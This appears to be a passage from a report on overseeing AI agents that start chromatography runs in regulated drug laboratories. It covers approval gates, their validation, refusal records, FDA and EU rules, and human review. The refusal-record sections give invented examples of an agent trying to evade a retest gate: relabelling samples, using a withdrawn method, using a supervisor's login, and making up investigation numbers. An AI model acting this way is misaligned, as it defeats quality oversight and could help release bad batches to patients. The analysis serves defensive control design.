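The evidence for the proposal is limited. It consists of interviews with 18 industrial experts and a review of 20 software systems. The experts were all recruited through the network of Intellegens, the company that employs most of the researchers. Three families of language models rated the software systems, and only two systems scored reasonably high on both flexibility and control. Both check single commands. The full design is still a proposal, and Strickland and colleagues call testing it in use their most pressing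 next step.

They expect the main drawback to be limited coverage, because a gate of this kind blocks any workflow that nobody has defined. That could be a serious obstacle in research, but a quality-control laboratory is supposed to run only approved methods anyway, so the restriction mostly enforces an existing duty. Somebody still has to update the definitions whenever a method changes. A valid request can also be scientifically wrong, as the mirrors were.

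A stricter version lets the model fill in only a short form. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), a model turns a researcher's question into a structured intent, for example converting "European population" to the code EUR. Conventional software then builds the workflow, and the same intent always gives the same workflow. A person must validate the plan before it runs. *ChatSpatial*, a tool for analysing gene activity in tissue, similarly lets the model choose only from tool definitions that its developers validated beforehand.

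For an assay, the agent might supply only a sample number, a test name and a reason, and ordinary code would look up the method and build the injection sequence. The laboratory could then validate that code much as it validates any other software. The remaining risk is that the agent enters the wrong value, such as sample 21 instead of sample 12, and the schema accepts it because both samples exist.

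### Boundaries for self-driving laboratories

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a wider framework for self-driving laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out. A separate "safety kernel" makes the final decision on every action. It works from an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system may operate, which the paper writes as a list of inequalities:

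$$c_i(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the state of the laboratory. A column limit of 60 °C becomes $c_1 = T - 60$, which is positive at 65 °C, so that state is forbidden. A laboratory could similarly express a retest limit as the number of retests used minus the number allowed. A condition such as "the scientific justification is adequate" doesn't reduce to an inequality, so a person has to judge it.

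Each action then goes through a fixed series of steps. The agent creates a request, and the system reserves the equipment and records its state. The system then simulates the action and checks the simulated outcome against the limits. If the outcome passes, the system carries out the action and confirms that the real outcome matches the plan. If any step fails, the system aborts and logs the failure.

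Two of these steps would be especially useful for AI-initiated runs. Reserving the sample prevents two agents from both using the last permitted retest. Confirming the outcome addresses a hazard that Penkov and colleagues found in their own interface, where "accepted" meant only that the software had received the command. If the connection drops after a command, the agent can't tell whether the machine acted on it. Their bridge therefore never repeats a command that changes something, since doing so could start the same run twice.

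Another part of the framework fits regulated work less well. When an agent's command $u_{AI}$ would break a limit during operation, the controller replaces it with the closest safe command:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{AI}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety limits}$$

If the agent requests a column temperature of 65 °C, the controller might set it to 60 °C to protect the column. But if the approved method specifies 40 °C, the run follows neither the method nor the request. A GMP gate should refuse the request and leave the correction to someone with authority over the method. An automatic correction makes sense in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in pressure, if the system records both values and marks the run as aborted.

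*Safe-SDL* also describes levels of autonomy, from human approval of each step to independent operation within strict limits. A system moves up a level after enough work without incidents and drops back automatically after an incident. The paper draws on existing systems but leaves results from deploying the framework itself to later versions, so these are still design proposals.

### Validating a gate

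Part 11 requires firms to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent intended performance. Validating a gate starts with a requirement specific enough to test. "The system shall control retests" is too vague. A better version is "The system shall not start a retest unless the quality unit has approved that test on that sample, and the approval is unused." The laboratory can then write tests, most of them requests that the gate should refuse.

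| Test request | Expected outcome | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Retest with no approval | Refuse | The gate only warns |
| Approval for a different sample | Refuse | The gate checks that an approval exists, but not what it covers |
| Method changed after approval | Refuse | The approval isn't tied to the contents |
| Same approval used again | Refuse | Approvals can be reused |
| Two requests at once with one approval | Pass one, refuse one | Both requests read the approval before either uses it |
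| Same tablets under a new sample number | Refuse | The gate can't link the two numbers |
| Approval database offline | Refuse | The gate opens when it can't check |
| Valid, unused approval | Pass | The gate also blocks legitimate work |

The tester should check the instrument as well as the system's reply, because a system can return "refused" after it has already passed the command on. Some tests may expose a gap in the requirement. For example, the test with a new sample number will fail unless the laboratory has decided how software should recognise that two numbers refer to the same tablets.

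Under change control, the laboratory should repeat the affected tests whenever somebody changes the gate's rules, the CDS or the agent's tools. Penkov and colleagues did this on a small scale, testing the agent's notebook access before the campaign and again after an update that let the agent write to the notebook. The server still blocked access to the records they were withholding. A new version of the model doesn't change a gate that sits outside it, but it may change the requests that reach the gate, so the laboratory should at least review a sample of them. Part 11 also requires change control for the system's documentation, with a chronological record of each revision.

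In a periodic review, a firm looks for problems that accumulate without any formal change. Clause 11 of the 2011 European annex requires firms to check periodically that their systems remain valid. For a gate, the reviewer might look for forgotten bypass accounts, tokens that nobody revoked, and limits that people have raised several times.

The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, could help a laboratory decide how much testing to do. It recommends matching the effort to the risk, with detailed scripted tests where a software failure could compromise safety and more informal testing elsewhere. The guidance covers production and quality-system software at medical device manufacturers, so a drug laboratory can apply the same reasoning, but the guidance doesn't replace the drug regulations or Part 11. A gate on retests deserves thorough testing because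 a failure could contribute to the release of a bad batch.

### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose the laboratory sends 300 forbidden requests and the gate refuses them all. If the gate really lets through a fraction $p$ of such requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no breach is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

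The tests are therefore compatible with a breach rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an agent that made 2,000 forbidden requests a year could get about 20 through. Lowering the upper limit on the breach rate to 0.1% would require about 3,000 tests without a breach, while a single breach in 300 tests would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%.

Independent test trials are hard to achieve with software. A deterministic check always gives the same output for the same input, so if it refuses a request once, it will refuse the same request 300 times. Sending 300 different requests that all lack an approval is hardly better, because they may all run the same line of code.

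The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the requests the gate will receive in use. Testers choose cases they can think of, and an agent may produce others. It can also change a refused request and try again, which makes its later requests more likely to get through a gap. Wang and colleagues ran 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests designed to get past their own filter. These attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, and according to Penkov and colleagues they showed that a script could evade the check that reads the code before simulation. The share that succeeded wouldn't estimate the breach rate in normal use, because the researchers chose the scripts because they might succeed.

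In the same campaign, the filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. By the same formula, the false refusal rate for scripts like those is probably below 0.5%.

Real requests are more representative, but they may contain few forbidden ones. If a laboratory samples 300 at random and only six should have been refused, six correct refusals give an upper limit of 39% on the rate at which the gate approves forbidden requests. The limit would be 1% only if all 300 had been forbidden and correctly refused. This also weakens the proposal in *Safe-SDL* to grant more autonomy after hundreds of successful operations, because those operations aren't evidence that a gate would stop a dangerous request if it has never received one.

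A laboratory can test an approval gate with both real requests and designed tests. Before the gate goes live, it could run for a few months alongside the existing process, recording what it would have decided while people make the actual decisions. Each disagreement needs an explanation, and each request the gate would have wrongly passed should become a permanent test case. The designed tests then cover the rare forbidden requests, including those no agent has made yet.

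## Refused requests and their recorded reasons

A laboratory that records only what its instruments do will have no record of the requests that an approval gate blocks, because the instrument never runs. An inspector might see a failing assay on Monday and an approved retest on Wednesday, but not the four repeats that the agent requested in between. To show those attempts, the laboratory has to record each refusal, meaning each time a gate blocks a request.

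### Refusals and similar events

Software may label all five of these events "error" or "rejected", but they need different follow-up.

| Event | What decides it | Does anything reach the instrument? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A gate, because a condition is unmet | No | Nobody has approved a retest of this sample |
| Deferral | A gate or queue, because something is busy | Not yet | Another sequence is using the chromatograph |
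| Failed run | A fault, or a person who stops the run | Yes | The pump loses pressure at 4.2 minutes |
| Denial | A person | No | Rossi reads the request and clicks "Deny" |
| Model declines | The language model | No, because it sends no request | The model writes that it shouldn't repeat a failed test |

Mistaking a failed run for a refusal does the most harm, because the FDA expects firms to investigate aborted injections. If the software records an aborted injection as "refused", nobody may look for the partial chromatogram, which may already have shown a small peak. A laboratory should therefore record a refusal only if the instrument's own log confirms that nothing started. If the connection dropped just after the command, the laboratory should treat the event as a failed run until somebody has checked.

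A deferred request can run later without changes, but a refused one can't run until somebody changes something, such as the method or the approval. Some systems discard a deferred request, so the agent has to send it again. The log then contains two requests for one test, and a reviewer who can't link them may count an extra attempt.

When a model declines to send a request, no rule has been applied, and the same model might send the request the next time. The event belongs in the transcript, but it is not evidence of whether the gate works. If the model declines to request a stability test that is due, no gate will detect the omission, because gates examine only the requests they receive.

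### What a refusal record should contain

In this invented example, the agent requests a repeat one minute after the failing assay of 94.7%.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Number 4127: assay of batch 12, method version 4, with the full text as sent | Whether a later request was the same one with a small change |
| Requester | The trend agent, its model version, and the request that caused this one | Whether the agent or a person wanted the repeat |
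| Rule and version | Retest rule, version 2 | Whether the gate applied the rule in force that day |
| Unmet condition | No unused quality-unit approval for a retest of this sample | What would have had to change |
| Time | 14:03:10, with the time zone | Whether the request came after the failing result |
| What followed | Request 4131 at 14:06 for the same tablets, also refused | Whether the agent stopped, waited or tried another route |

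The refusal reason is the condition that the request did not meet. "Request not permitted" is a poor entry because it would fit any refusal. The gate's software can instead copy the condition from the rule that the request failed. A reason copied this way is much stronger evidence than the agent's stated reason for the request, which is generated text.

Many gates stop at the first unmet condition. That saves time, but the record then omits any other unmet conditions. If request 4127 also named the wrong method, a reviewer would learn only about the missing approval. Where the remaining checks have no side effects, the gate could run them and list every failure.

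The record should also keep the message that the agent received, which may be shorter than the full reason. A detailed message helps an agent correct a mistake, but it also shows the agent how to get past the gate. An agent that receives "investigation number missing" might make up a plausible number, so the gate has to look the number up in the quality unit's system, where the agent can't create one.

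Nobody can fill in the last field at the time the gate refuses a request. An append-only log doesn't allow edits, so the software adds the information in later entries that carry the refused request's number. Where it can, the software needs to link requests by the physical tablets, because a new request for the same tablets may use a different sample number.

### Whether current rules require the record

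A firm that does not record refused requests can cite the wording of § 11.10(e) in its defense. The audit trail must cover operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete electronic records, and a request that the gate stops may do none of these.

The clause's history supports this reading. The FDA first proposed an audit trail of every operation that writes to a file, but dropped the idea after objections. In the preamble to the final rule, published in the Federal Register of 20 March 1997, the agency explained that the trail should generally cover actions important enough that a firm would have recorded them on paper, and need not capture a typing error that the operator corrects before saving. Its main concern at the time was the integrity of human actions, and it said it would propose changes if experience showed a need for audit trails of device operations. The preamble also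 limits § 11.10(e) to records that other regulations require, so a firm could argue that it need not record a test that never took place.

The FDA also enforces the clause lightly. In its guidance on the scope of Part 11, the agency said it didn't intend to enforce the audit-trail requirements, as explained in that guidance, while it re-examined the regulation. In its 2018 data-integrity guidance, it still described the re-examination as pending.

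The case for a duty to record refusals starts with eCFR's *§ 11.300 Controls for identification codes/passwords*. Paragraph (d) requires firms to detect any attempt at unauthorized use of a password or identification code, and to report it to the system's security unit "in an immediate and urgent manner". The 1997 preamble compares the proper response to the response to a fire alarm. According to the preamble, a single typing error may not be an attempt at misuse, but several errors in short succession might be, and so might one error under the login of somebody who is away. A firm can't recognise such a pattern unless it records the individual failures. The FDA's list of requirements it doesn't intend to enforce covers validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying, but not § 11.300(d).

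The duty in section 11.300(d) covers only misuse of the codes and passwords used for signatures. It clearly applies if the agent tries Rossi's password to approve its own retest. It hardly covers the more likely case, in which the agent uses its own credentials to request a retest it is not allowed to have.

The complete-data rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers data from tests, and a refused request produces none. The request can still explain something in the file, such as why a required result is missing. A request for a repeat one minute after a failure is part of the history of that failure, which § 211.192 requires the firm to investigate thoroughly and in writing. An investigator who doesn't know that the agent tried four times to get another result is missing a relevant fact. These underlying rules apply whatever happens to Part 11, and the FDA states that it can take action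 under them.

The 2018 guidance also includes attempts to access a system among the events that audit trails track, so even a failed attempt can matter. It recommends that firms keep incomplete or erroneous forms, with a written justification for replacing them. A refused electronic request is quite similar to an erroneous form.

The American rules don't seem to impose a general duty to record refusals, and the current European annex, whose audit-trail clause covers changes and deletions, leaves much the same gap. Some refusals do fall under a specific duty, but the laboratory can't always recognise them when they occur, since a refused request may become relevant only when somebody investigates the batch a month later. A few lines of text take up little storage, so it is sensible to record every refusal. None of these rules prescribes the fields, and the preamble expressly leaves it to the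 regulations on the underlying records to require reasons for changes, so the firm has to make the refusal reason compulsory itself.

### A chromatography campaign in Toronto

Liu and colleagues sorted the refusals by type in their chromatography campaign at a University of Toronto research laboratory. The chemists wanted to know which oxidant best joins two molecules of p-toluidine to form an azo dye. They prepared 28 wells by hand, with six oxidant systems at four loadings and four controls. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5. Potassium permanganate gave by far the most product, and a separate integration in the vendor's software identified the same best well.

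The researcher authorised the work in two places. An approval card showed the wells, the objective, the injection limit and the method, which the software had already checked for compatibility with the instrument. Clicking "Approve" authorised the whole campaign. A separate execution switch controlled whether the agent could register plates and submit single injections directly. The researcher could turn the switch off at any time, and this took effect before the agent next changed anything.

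Clicking "Deny" leaves the plan as a draft, which the agent can revise and resubmit. The statuses are draft, approved, executing, completed and abandoned, so a denied plan has the same status as an unread one. A GMP laboratory would need a "denied" status that records who denied the plan and why.

Each request to the instrument went through a chain of checks:

1. Software in the agent's own process checked the command's settings, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the method.
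2. The server holding the experiment records checked the agent's access to the project and the existence of the sample. It then created a measurement record marked "submitted".
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument, compared the method with an approved list, and checked the queue and the instrument's state.
4. After submission, software immediately checked whether the run had failed to start.

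The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran | Agent's reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution switched off | 1 | Agent's process | Posted the request for the researcher to review |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | Agent's process | Adjusted its approach |
| Another session had the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer | Resubmitted the wells one at a time |
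| Identical call repeated | 3 | Agent's process | Adjusted its approach |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Agent's process | Adjusted its approach |
| Queue of 20 runs full | 1 | Instrument's computer | Deferred the request |

The paper gives only a general description, "adjusted its approach", for those three types. The repeated calls could have become a loop, so it would be useful to know whether the agent stopped after one refusal or needed all three.

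The three requests that stopped at the instrument's computer were deferrals, since the instrument or its queue was busy. The answer to the Part 11 question can depend heavily on software design. Here, the server created a "submitted" record before a request reached that computer, so the three deferrals had such a record. The other nine requests stopped earlier and had none. In a GMP laboratory with the same design, § 11.10(e) would more plausibly cover the three deferrals than the nine refusals, although the deferrals matter less.

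Only one of the 12 requests, the injection submitted with the execution switch off, went beyond what the researcher had authorised at that point. The others concerned duplicates and availability. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the campaign provides no evidence on how the method and injection-limit checks, the two most important for a quality-control laboratory, respond to a forbidden request.

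The agent's instructions described a refusal as information for correcting the request. This works well when the queue is full, but after a refused retest the agent might "correct" the request by submitting the same tablets under another sample number. The gate's reply could include a code that distinguishes "try again later" from "stop and tell a person". After a stop code, the agent's software, not the model, should block further requests for those tablets until somebody responds.

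### Events missing from the count

Another refusal occurred after the researchers had exported the log used for the count. Two wells, B2 and C4, had given no usable data, and the researcher asked the agent to rerun both. The agent resubmitted B2, but somebody was operating the instrument directly through the vendor's software, so the service refused the request and B2 was never measured again. For C4, the paper reports only that no further injection was logged. For a batch record, the laboratory would have to establish whether the agent had requested C4.

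The most important change to the campaign's limits was the increase from 20 to 30 injections outside the approval step. It produced no refusal because no request had reached the old limit, so a reviewer who read only the refusals would not learn of it. Reviewers therefore have to read refusal records alongside a log of changes to the limits.

The limit also covered only 20 of the instrument's 32 injections. The other twelve were eleven single injections made before the researcher approved the campaign and one solvent blank run during method development. Excluding them was reasonable for a screening experiment, but a retest limit that ignores earlier injections of the same sample would be close to useless.

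Liu and colleagues' emergency stop is designed to turn off the agent's execution, refuse new submissions and keep new results from restarting the agent until a person releases the stop. An injection already under way continues. They didn't test the stop during the campaign, nor did they test the control that cancels the agent's current turn or a campaign that pauses for human review when a preset condition occurs. A regulated laboratory would have to press the stop during a validation exercise, submit requests and check that each one is refused with the right reason. It should also find out what happens to runs already waiting in the queue. According to the 1997 preamble, pressing an emergency stop falls outside Part 11's authority checks, so a firm could let anyone in the laboratory press it and restrict only who may release it.

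### Uses of refusal records

Refusals can expose a badly set limit. If a gate refuses 40 requests in a month because the column temperature is 41 °C, and the approved method allows 38 to 42 °C, somebody has probably entered the wrong range in the gate. Justifying a correction requires this comparison with the approved method, because a large number of refusals could also come from an agent that keeps requesting forbidden retests.

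Refusal records can also reveal when an agent is stuck in a loop. Six of the 12 refused requests in Toronto were repeated calls or requests for wells already in the queue. Each was harmless, but without the checks they could have used up instrument time and part of the injection limit. A simple rule can flag repeated requests and pause the agent, for example after three identical requests within ten minutes.

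Attempts to exceed authority are harder to find, because the agent may change the request each time. After the refusal at 14:03, an agent might try this sequence:

| Time | Request | Refusal reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | The same tablets under a new sample number | Tablets already have a failing result |
| 14:08 | The same tablets in a run labelled "test" | Test runs may not use batch samples |
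| 14:11 | The same tablets by an older method | Method withdrawn |
| 14:15 | Approval of the retest, using Rossi's login | Login not valid from the agent's server |

A monthly summary by reason would show one refusal of each type, which looks routine. Grouped by batch, the same entries show an agent making four more attempts in 12 minutes to get around a failing result. The last entry also records an attempt to use somebody else's credentials, so it should reach the security unit immediately.

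The FDA's 2018 guidance gives alert records as an example of audit trails that may suit a risk-based review schedule. A laboratory might review refusals caused by a full queue once a month, but it should review refused retests with the batch before release.

### What the number of refusals can hide

The 12 Toronto requests make up 2.6% of the 465 tool calls, but most of an agent's calls may only read or analyse data, which a gate would rarely need to refuse. Ten of the 12 involved submitting a well, and the agent submitted 31 wells successfully. If each successful submission took one accepted request, the checks stopped 10 of 41 submissions, or 24%. Both percentages are correct, so a laboratory that reports a refusal rate has to specify what it counted.

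All 12 refusals occurred in the first 52 minutes. The checks refused nothing during most, and perhaps all, of the long later stretch in which the agent worked unattended. The agent may have adapted to the rules, the early refusals may have come from setting up the campaign, or the agent may have later made requests that no check was designed to catch. The log is equally consistent with all three explanations.

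An agent that knows the limits will also plan around them. The Toronto agent could see how many injections it had left before it chose the next well. In replays of the stored data, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection when the limit was tight. With a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st, though Liu and colleagues ran that version only once. The limit influenced the agent's requests before they reached any check. A reviewer would expect no refusals for exceeding the limit from an agent that plans within it, and so can learn little about the check from their absence.

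A low number can mean that the agent behaves well or that the gate is weak. Two invented laboratories show the difference.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forbidden requests | 10 | 100 |
| Share of forbidden requests that the gate catches | 100% | 10% |
| Refusals | 10 | 10 |
| Forbidden requests carried out | 0 | 90 |

The two laboratories' refusal logs look equally reassuring, although laboratory B has carried out 90 runs that it should have stopped. Reviewing accepted requests would reveal the difference. A reviewer who checks a random 200 of each laboratory's 990 accepted requests should find about 18 forbidden ones in laboratory B and none in laboratory A.

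The laboratory can also test the gate by sending it forbidden requests during normal operation. Out of 50 such requests, the gate in laboratory A can be expected to refuse all of them, and the gate in laboratory B only about five. The requests should use dummy samples, so that no real test starts on a batch if the gate wrongly approves one. The record should name the tester as the requester, or the next reviewer will blame the agent for the requests.

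## What human approval has to amount to

"A person approved it" can describe three different decisions about one AI-initiated run. One person allows the agent's request, a colleague later reviews the data, and someone finally decides whether to release the batch to patients. A signature for one decision can't replace a signature for another, because each decision is about something different.

| Decision | Question | Who decides | Legal basis |
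|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising the run | Should the laboratory do this test on this sample now? | A supervisor, or the quality unit for a retest | No rule for each run; §§ 211.22(c) and 211.160(a) cover the procedures behind it |
| Second-person review | Do the original records support the reported result? | Somebody other than the tester | § 211.194(a)(8) |
| Batch decision | May the firm release this batch? | The quality unit; in the EU, a Qualified Person certifies | § 211.22(a); EU Annex 16 |

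### The legal basis of each decision

The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't require a person to authorise every run. Under § 211.22(c), the quality unit approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Under § 211.160(a), it also reviews and approves sampling plans and test procedures. A run listed in an approved plan is therefore already authorised. The laboratory must also record and justify any deviation from a sampling plan, and an extra assay that an agent devises is arguably such a deviation. The justification would be hard to defend if only the agent had considered it.

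Second-person review has a firmer basis, because the laboratory record must carry the initials or signatures of both the person who performed the test and a second person who has reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. Chromatography Online calls effective review of this kind one of the keys to data integrity. The reviewer has to open the chromatogram, because a reported result of 95.1% doesn't show which baseline produced it.

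For the batch decision, § 211.22(a) gives the quality unit authority to approve or reject the product and to check that any errors have been fully investigated. In Europe, the Qualified Person certifies each batch under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) and is responsible for its compliance with national law, the marketing authorisation and GMP, according to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that the Qualified Person must ensure some of these things personally but may delegate many tasks and rely on the firm's quality systems. Clause 1.7 makes this reliance conditional on ongoing assurance that it is well founded. If one of those systems includes an agent, that assurance has to come from something other than a supplier's brochure, such as regular tests of the gate and its reviewers, which might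 provide it.

### The first person in a two-person check

In 2008 the FDA changed its regulations so that automated equipment can replace one of the two people who perform and check certain manufacturing steps, such as weighing out ingredients. One person still has to check that the equipment worked. Several commenters asked the agency to extend the change to laboratory tests, but it declined. It explained in the preamble (reproduced on GovInfo) that "typically a person initiates the test" and makes sure that the right equipment is used and works properly. The FDA counted this person as the first of the two people and the reviewer as the second.

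The FDA's 2008 change did not relax § 211.194, which still requires the initials of the person who performed the test. An AI-initiated run removes part of what that first person did, so a firm might argue that the FDA's reason for treating laboratories differently no longer applies, because the equipment now performs the operation and a person verifies it. Before AI agents, a Chromatography Online column had already asked why the 2008 change left out the laboratory, and noted that the regulations predate extensive computerisation.

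In most laboratories an analyst still prepares the solutions and loads the vials, so somebody can honestly sign as the performer. That signature is harder to justify once robots take over the work. A supervisor who approves the agent's request from her phone has authorised the run without checking the instrument.

A second AI model can't replace human approval either. The FDA rejected a proposal to let automated equipment both perform a manufacturing step and check it, and § 211.194(a)(8) requires the reviewer to be a person.

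### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA applied these duties to the use of AI agents in a warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). Purolea was a small firm that made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA investigators visited in October 2025, the firm told them that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations and had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

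The investigators found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing beforehand that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The firm replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA called this overreliance. It also found a violation of § 211.22(c), because the firm had not reviewed the AI-generated documents to ensure they were accurate and complied with GMP.

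Purolea had already stopped production. The FDA wrote that if the company resumes and uses AI for GMP activities, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

This case supports only limited conclusions about AI, because a firm with so many other violations would have received a warning letter without it. Investigators also saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm released products without microbiological tests. Its quality unit hadn't ensured that anybody reviewed batch records before release. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considers the case a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) says it doesn't mean the agency is against AI.

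NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth to mention AI, while BioSpace describes it more narrowly as apparently the first to explicitly address AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing.

Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), later went a little further. He called AI a legitimate aid, but wanted an "expert" from the quality unit to clear and authorise any output or recommendation "before it can be acted upon", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), which quotes him second-hand from Inside Health Policy. On that wording, someone from the quality unit has to clear an AI-initiated run request before the first injection, and reviewing the data the next morning is too late.

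### How much review "any output" demands

Davis's wording suggests that "any output" means any output someone acts on, such as a request to inject a sample or a draft specification. A search for the last twenty assays would not need approval. Taken literally, the phrase would make agents useless, because a person would have to clear every tool call, and the agent in the Toronto chromatography campaign made 465 of them.

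The harder dispute is over how thoroughly people must review those outputs. The National Law Review article, also from Epstein Becker Green, describes a possible standard under which a firm reviews less as it validates the tool's reliability. The author thinks this could encourage innovation. Without clarity from the FDA, though, quality unit staff have little reason to review less, since they could be held responsible for a violation.

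The existing rules support a sliding scale. Section 211.68(b) bases the degree and frequency of input and output checks on the complexity and reliability of the computer system. In the 2008 preamble, the FDA said it didn't expect anyone to witness each component being added in an automated process, as long as there was a suitable system of human oversight. In the same preamble, it repeated its 1995 view that no automated system can completely replace human oversight, and insisted on human checks even for validated systems with real-time alarms.

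Others put more weight on human review. Spencer Todd, who runs a regulatory software company, told BioSpace that an expert has to review whatever AI generates, "because we're just not there yet". Vernessa Pollard of the law firm DLA Piper expects firms to validate the software for the specific use and keep a human in the loop.

The strict reading seems right for documents, because one bad specification affects every batch tested against it. It also adds little work, since the quality unit has to approve specifications anyway. The strict reading is less well supported for runs. The FDA cited §§ 211.22 and 211.100 in the letter, and neither requires the quality unit to approve each analysis. A firm could plausibly have the unit approve a deterministic rule that clears routine requests, such as first tests by approved methods. It is unsettled whether the FDA would accept approval of the rule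 as clearance of the outputs. Pollard expects guidance within a year or two.

Section 211.68(b) sets the amount of checking on a sliding scale, according to a system's complexity as well as its reliability. A language model is among the most complex kinds of software, so the scale gives a firm limited grounds for reviewing the agent less. To do so, the firm would have to show that the agent is reliable on unusual requests, which are the ones for which the firm has the least evidence.

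### Draft Annex 22 on human review

The PIC/S draft Annex 22 treats the reviewer as part of the process the firm has to control. Clause 3.3 applies where a model gives input to a person's decision and the firm has tested the model less as a result. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility, and the firm should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm should keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model, it may also need to review or test every output under a procedure.

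Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as a trade, in which a firm may test the model less if the person becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. Review of every output is thus the demanding end of the European scale, while Davis starts there. (For language models the trade is narrower still, because the draft keeps them out of critical steps, and qualified people must always be responsible for their outputs in the rest.)

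The draft doesn't list what a review record should contain. For an agent's request, a useful one would hold:

- the request and the earlier results, as the reviewer saw them
- the reviewer's name, and the times at which she opened the request and decided
- her decision, with a reason in her own words
- anything she changed

With those times, a laboratory would notice if someone approved 200 requests in 20 minutes, or one every six seconds. Speed alone proves little, since some requests are obvious.

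To measure a reviewer's performance, the laboratory needs requests for which it already knows the right decision. Suppose it plants 40 faulty requests, all using dummy samples, among her normal work over several months, and she catches 31. Her detection rate is 78%, but with only 40 trials the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 62% to 88%. The laboratory should also count the sound requests she refuses, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 40 faulty ones.

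Many firms accept a human reviewer whose miss rate nobody has measured, though few would accept a detector that missed a fifth of the faults without their knowledge.

### Whether a person in the loop catches errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. The best experiments on it come from medicine, where clinicians, like laboratory approvers, examine evidence that a machine has already interpreted.

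Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
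|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. All of them could see the image, so access to the original data wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were correct for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other. The average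 score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trained doctors failed to filter out many of the errors, although the trial had no group without AI and so can't show whether they would have done better alone.

Another difficulty for reviewers in a good laboratory is that most of what they see is fine. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If an agent improves until only one request in 100 is faulty, the person checking its requests may well get worse at finding the faulty one.

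None of these people were chemists approving assays, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to laboratories. Some laboratory checks are also much easier than reading a mammogram. For example, the quality unit either has or hasn't approved a retest of batch 12, however fluently the agent writes about it. Software should do these checks. A person still has to judge whether the reason is a good one or whether a baseline is fair, and these judgements are similar to the ones the radiologists made badly.

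An approval screen may reduce overreliance on the agent if it first shows the sample's history and asks whether another test is justified, and only then reveals the agent's stated reason. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing it. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants also liked them least, so laboratory staff will probably complain about a screen that works this way.

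A reviewer also has to be able to refuse. If refusing takes an hour of paperwork and approving takes one click, she can tell that the laboratory wants her to approve. And she needs to know the work. The 2008 preamble confirms that anyone who verifies an automated step needs the education, training and experience for that task, so approval rights alone don't qualify a night-shift manager.

### Two hundred runs a day

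Suppose agents request 200 runs a day, and a proper second-person review takes ten minutes:

$$200 \times 10 \text{ min} = 2{,}000 \text{ min} \approx 33 \text{ hours}$$

Carefully reviewing 200 runs a day would take more than four people working eight-hour days without a break. If each person can do six hours of careful review a day, which is optimistic, the laboratory needs six people. If it has only one reviewer and she works all eight hours, each run gets 2.4 minutes. That is enough time to sign the record, but not to open the chromatograms, check the integration and compare the weights with the balance.

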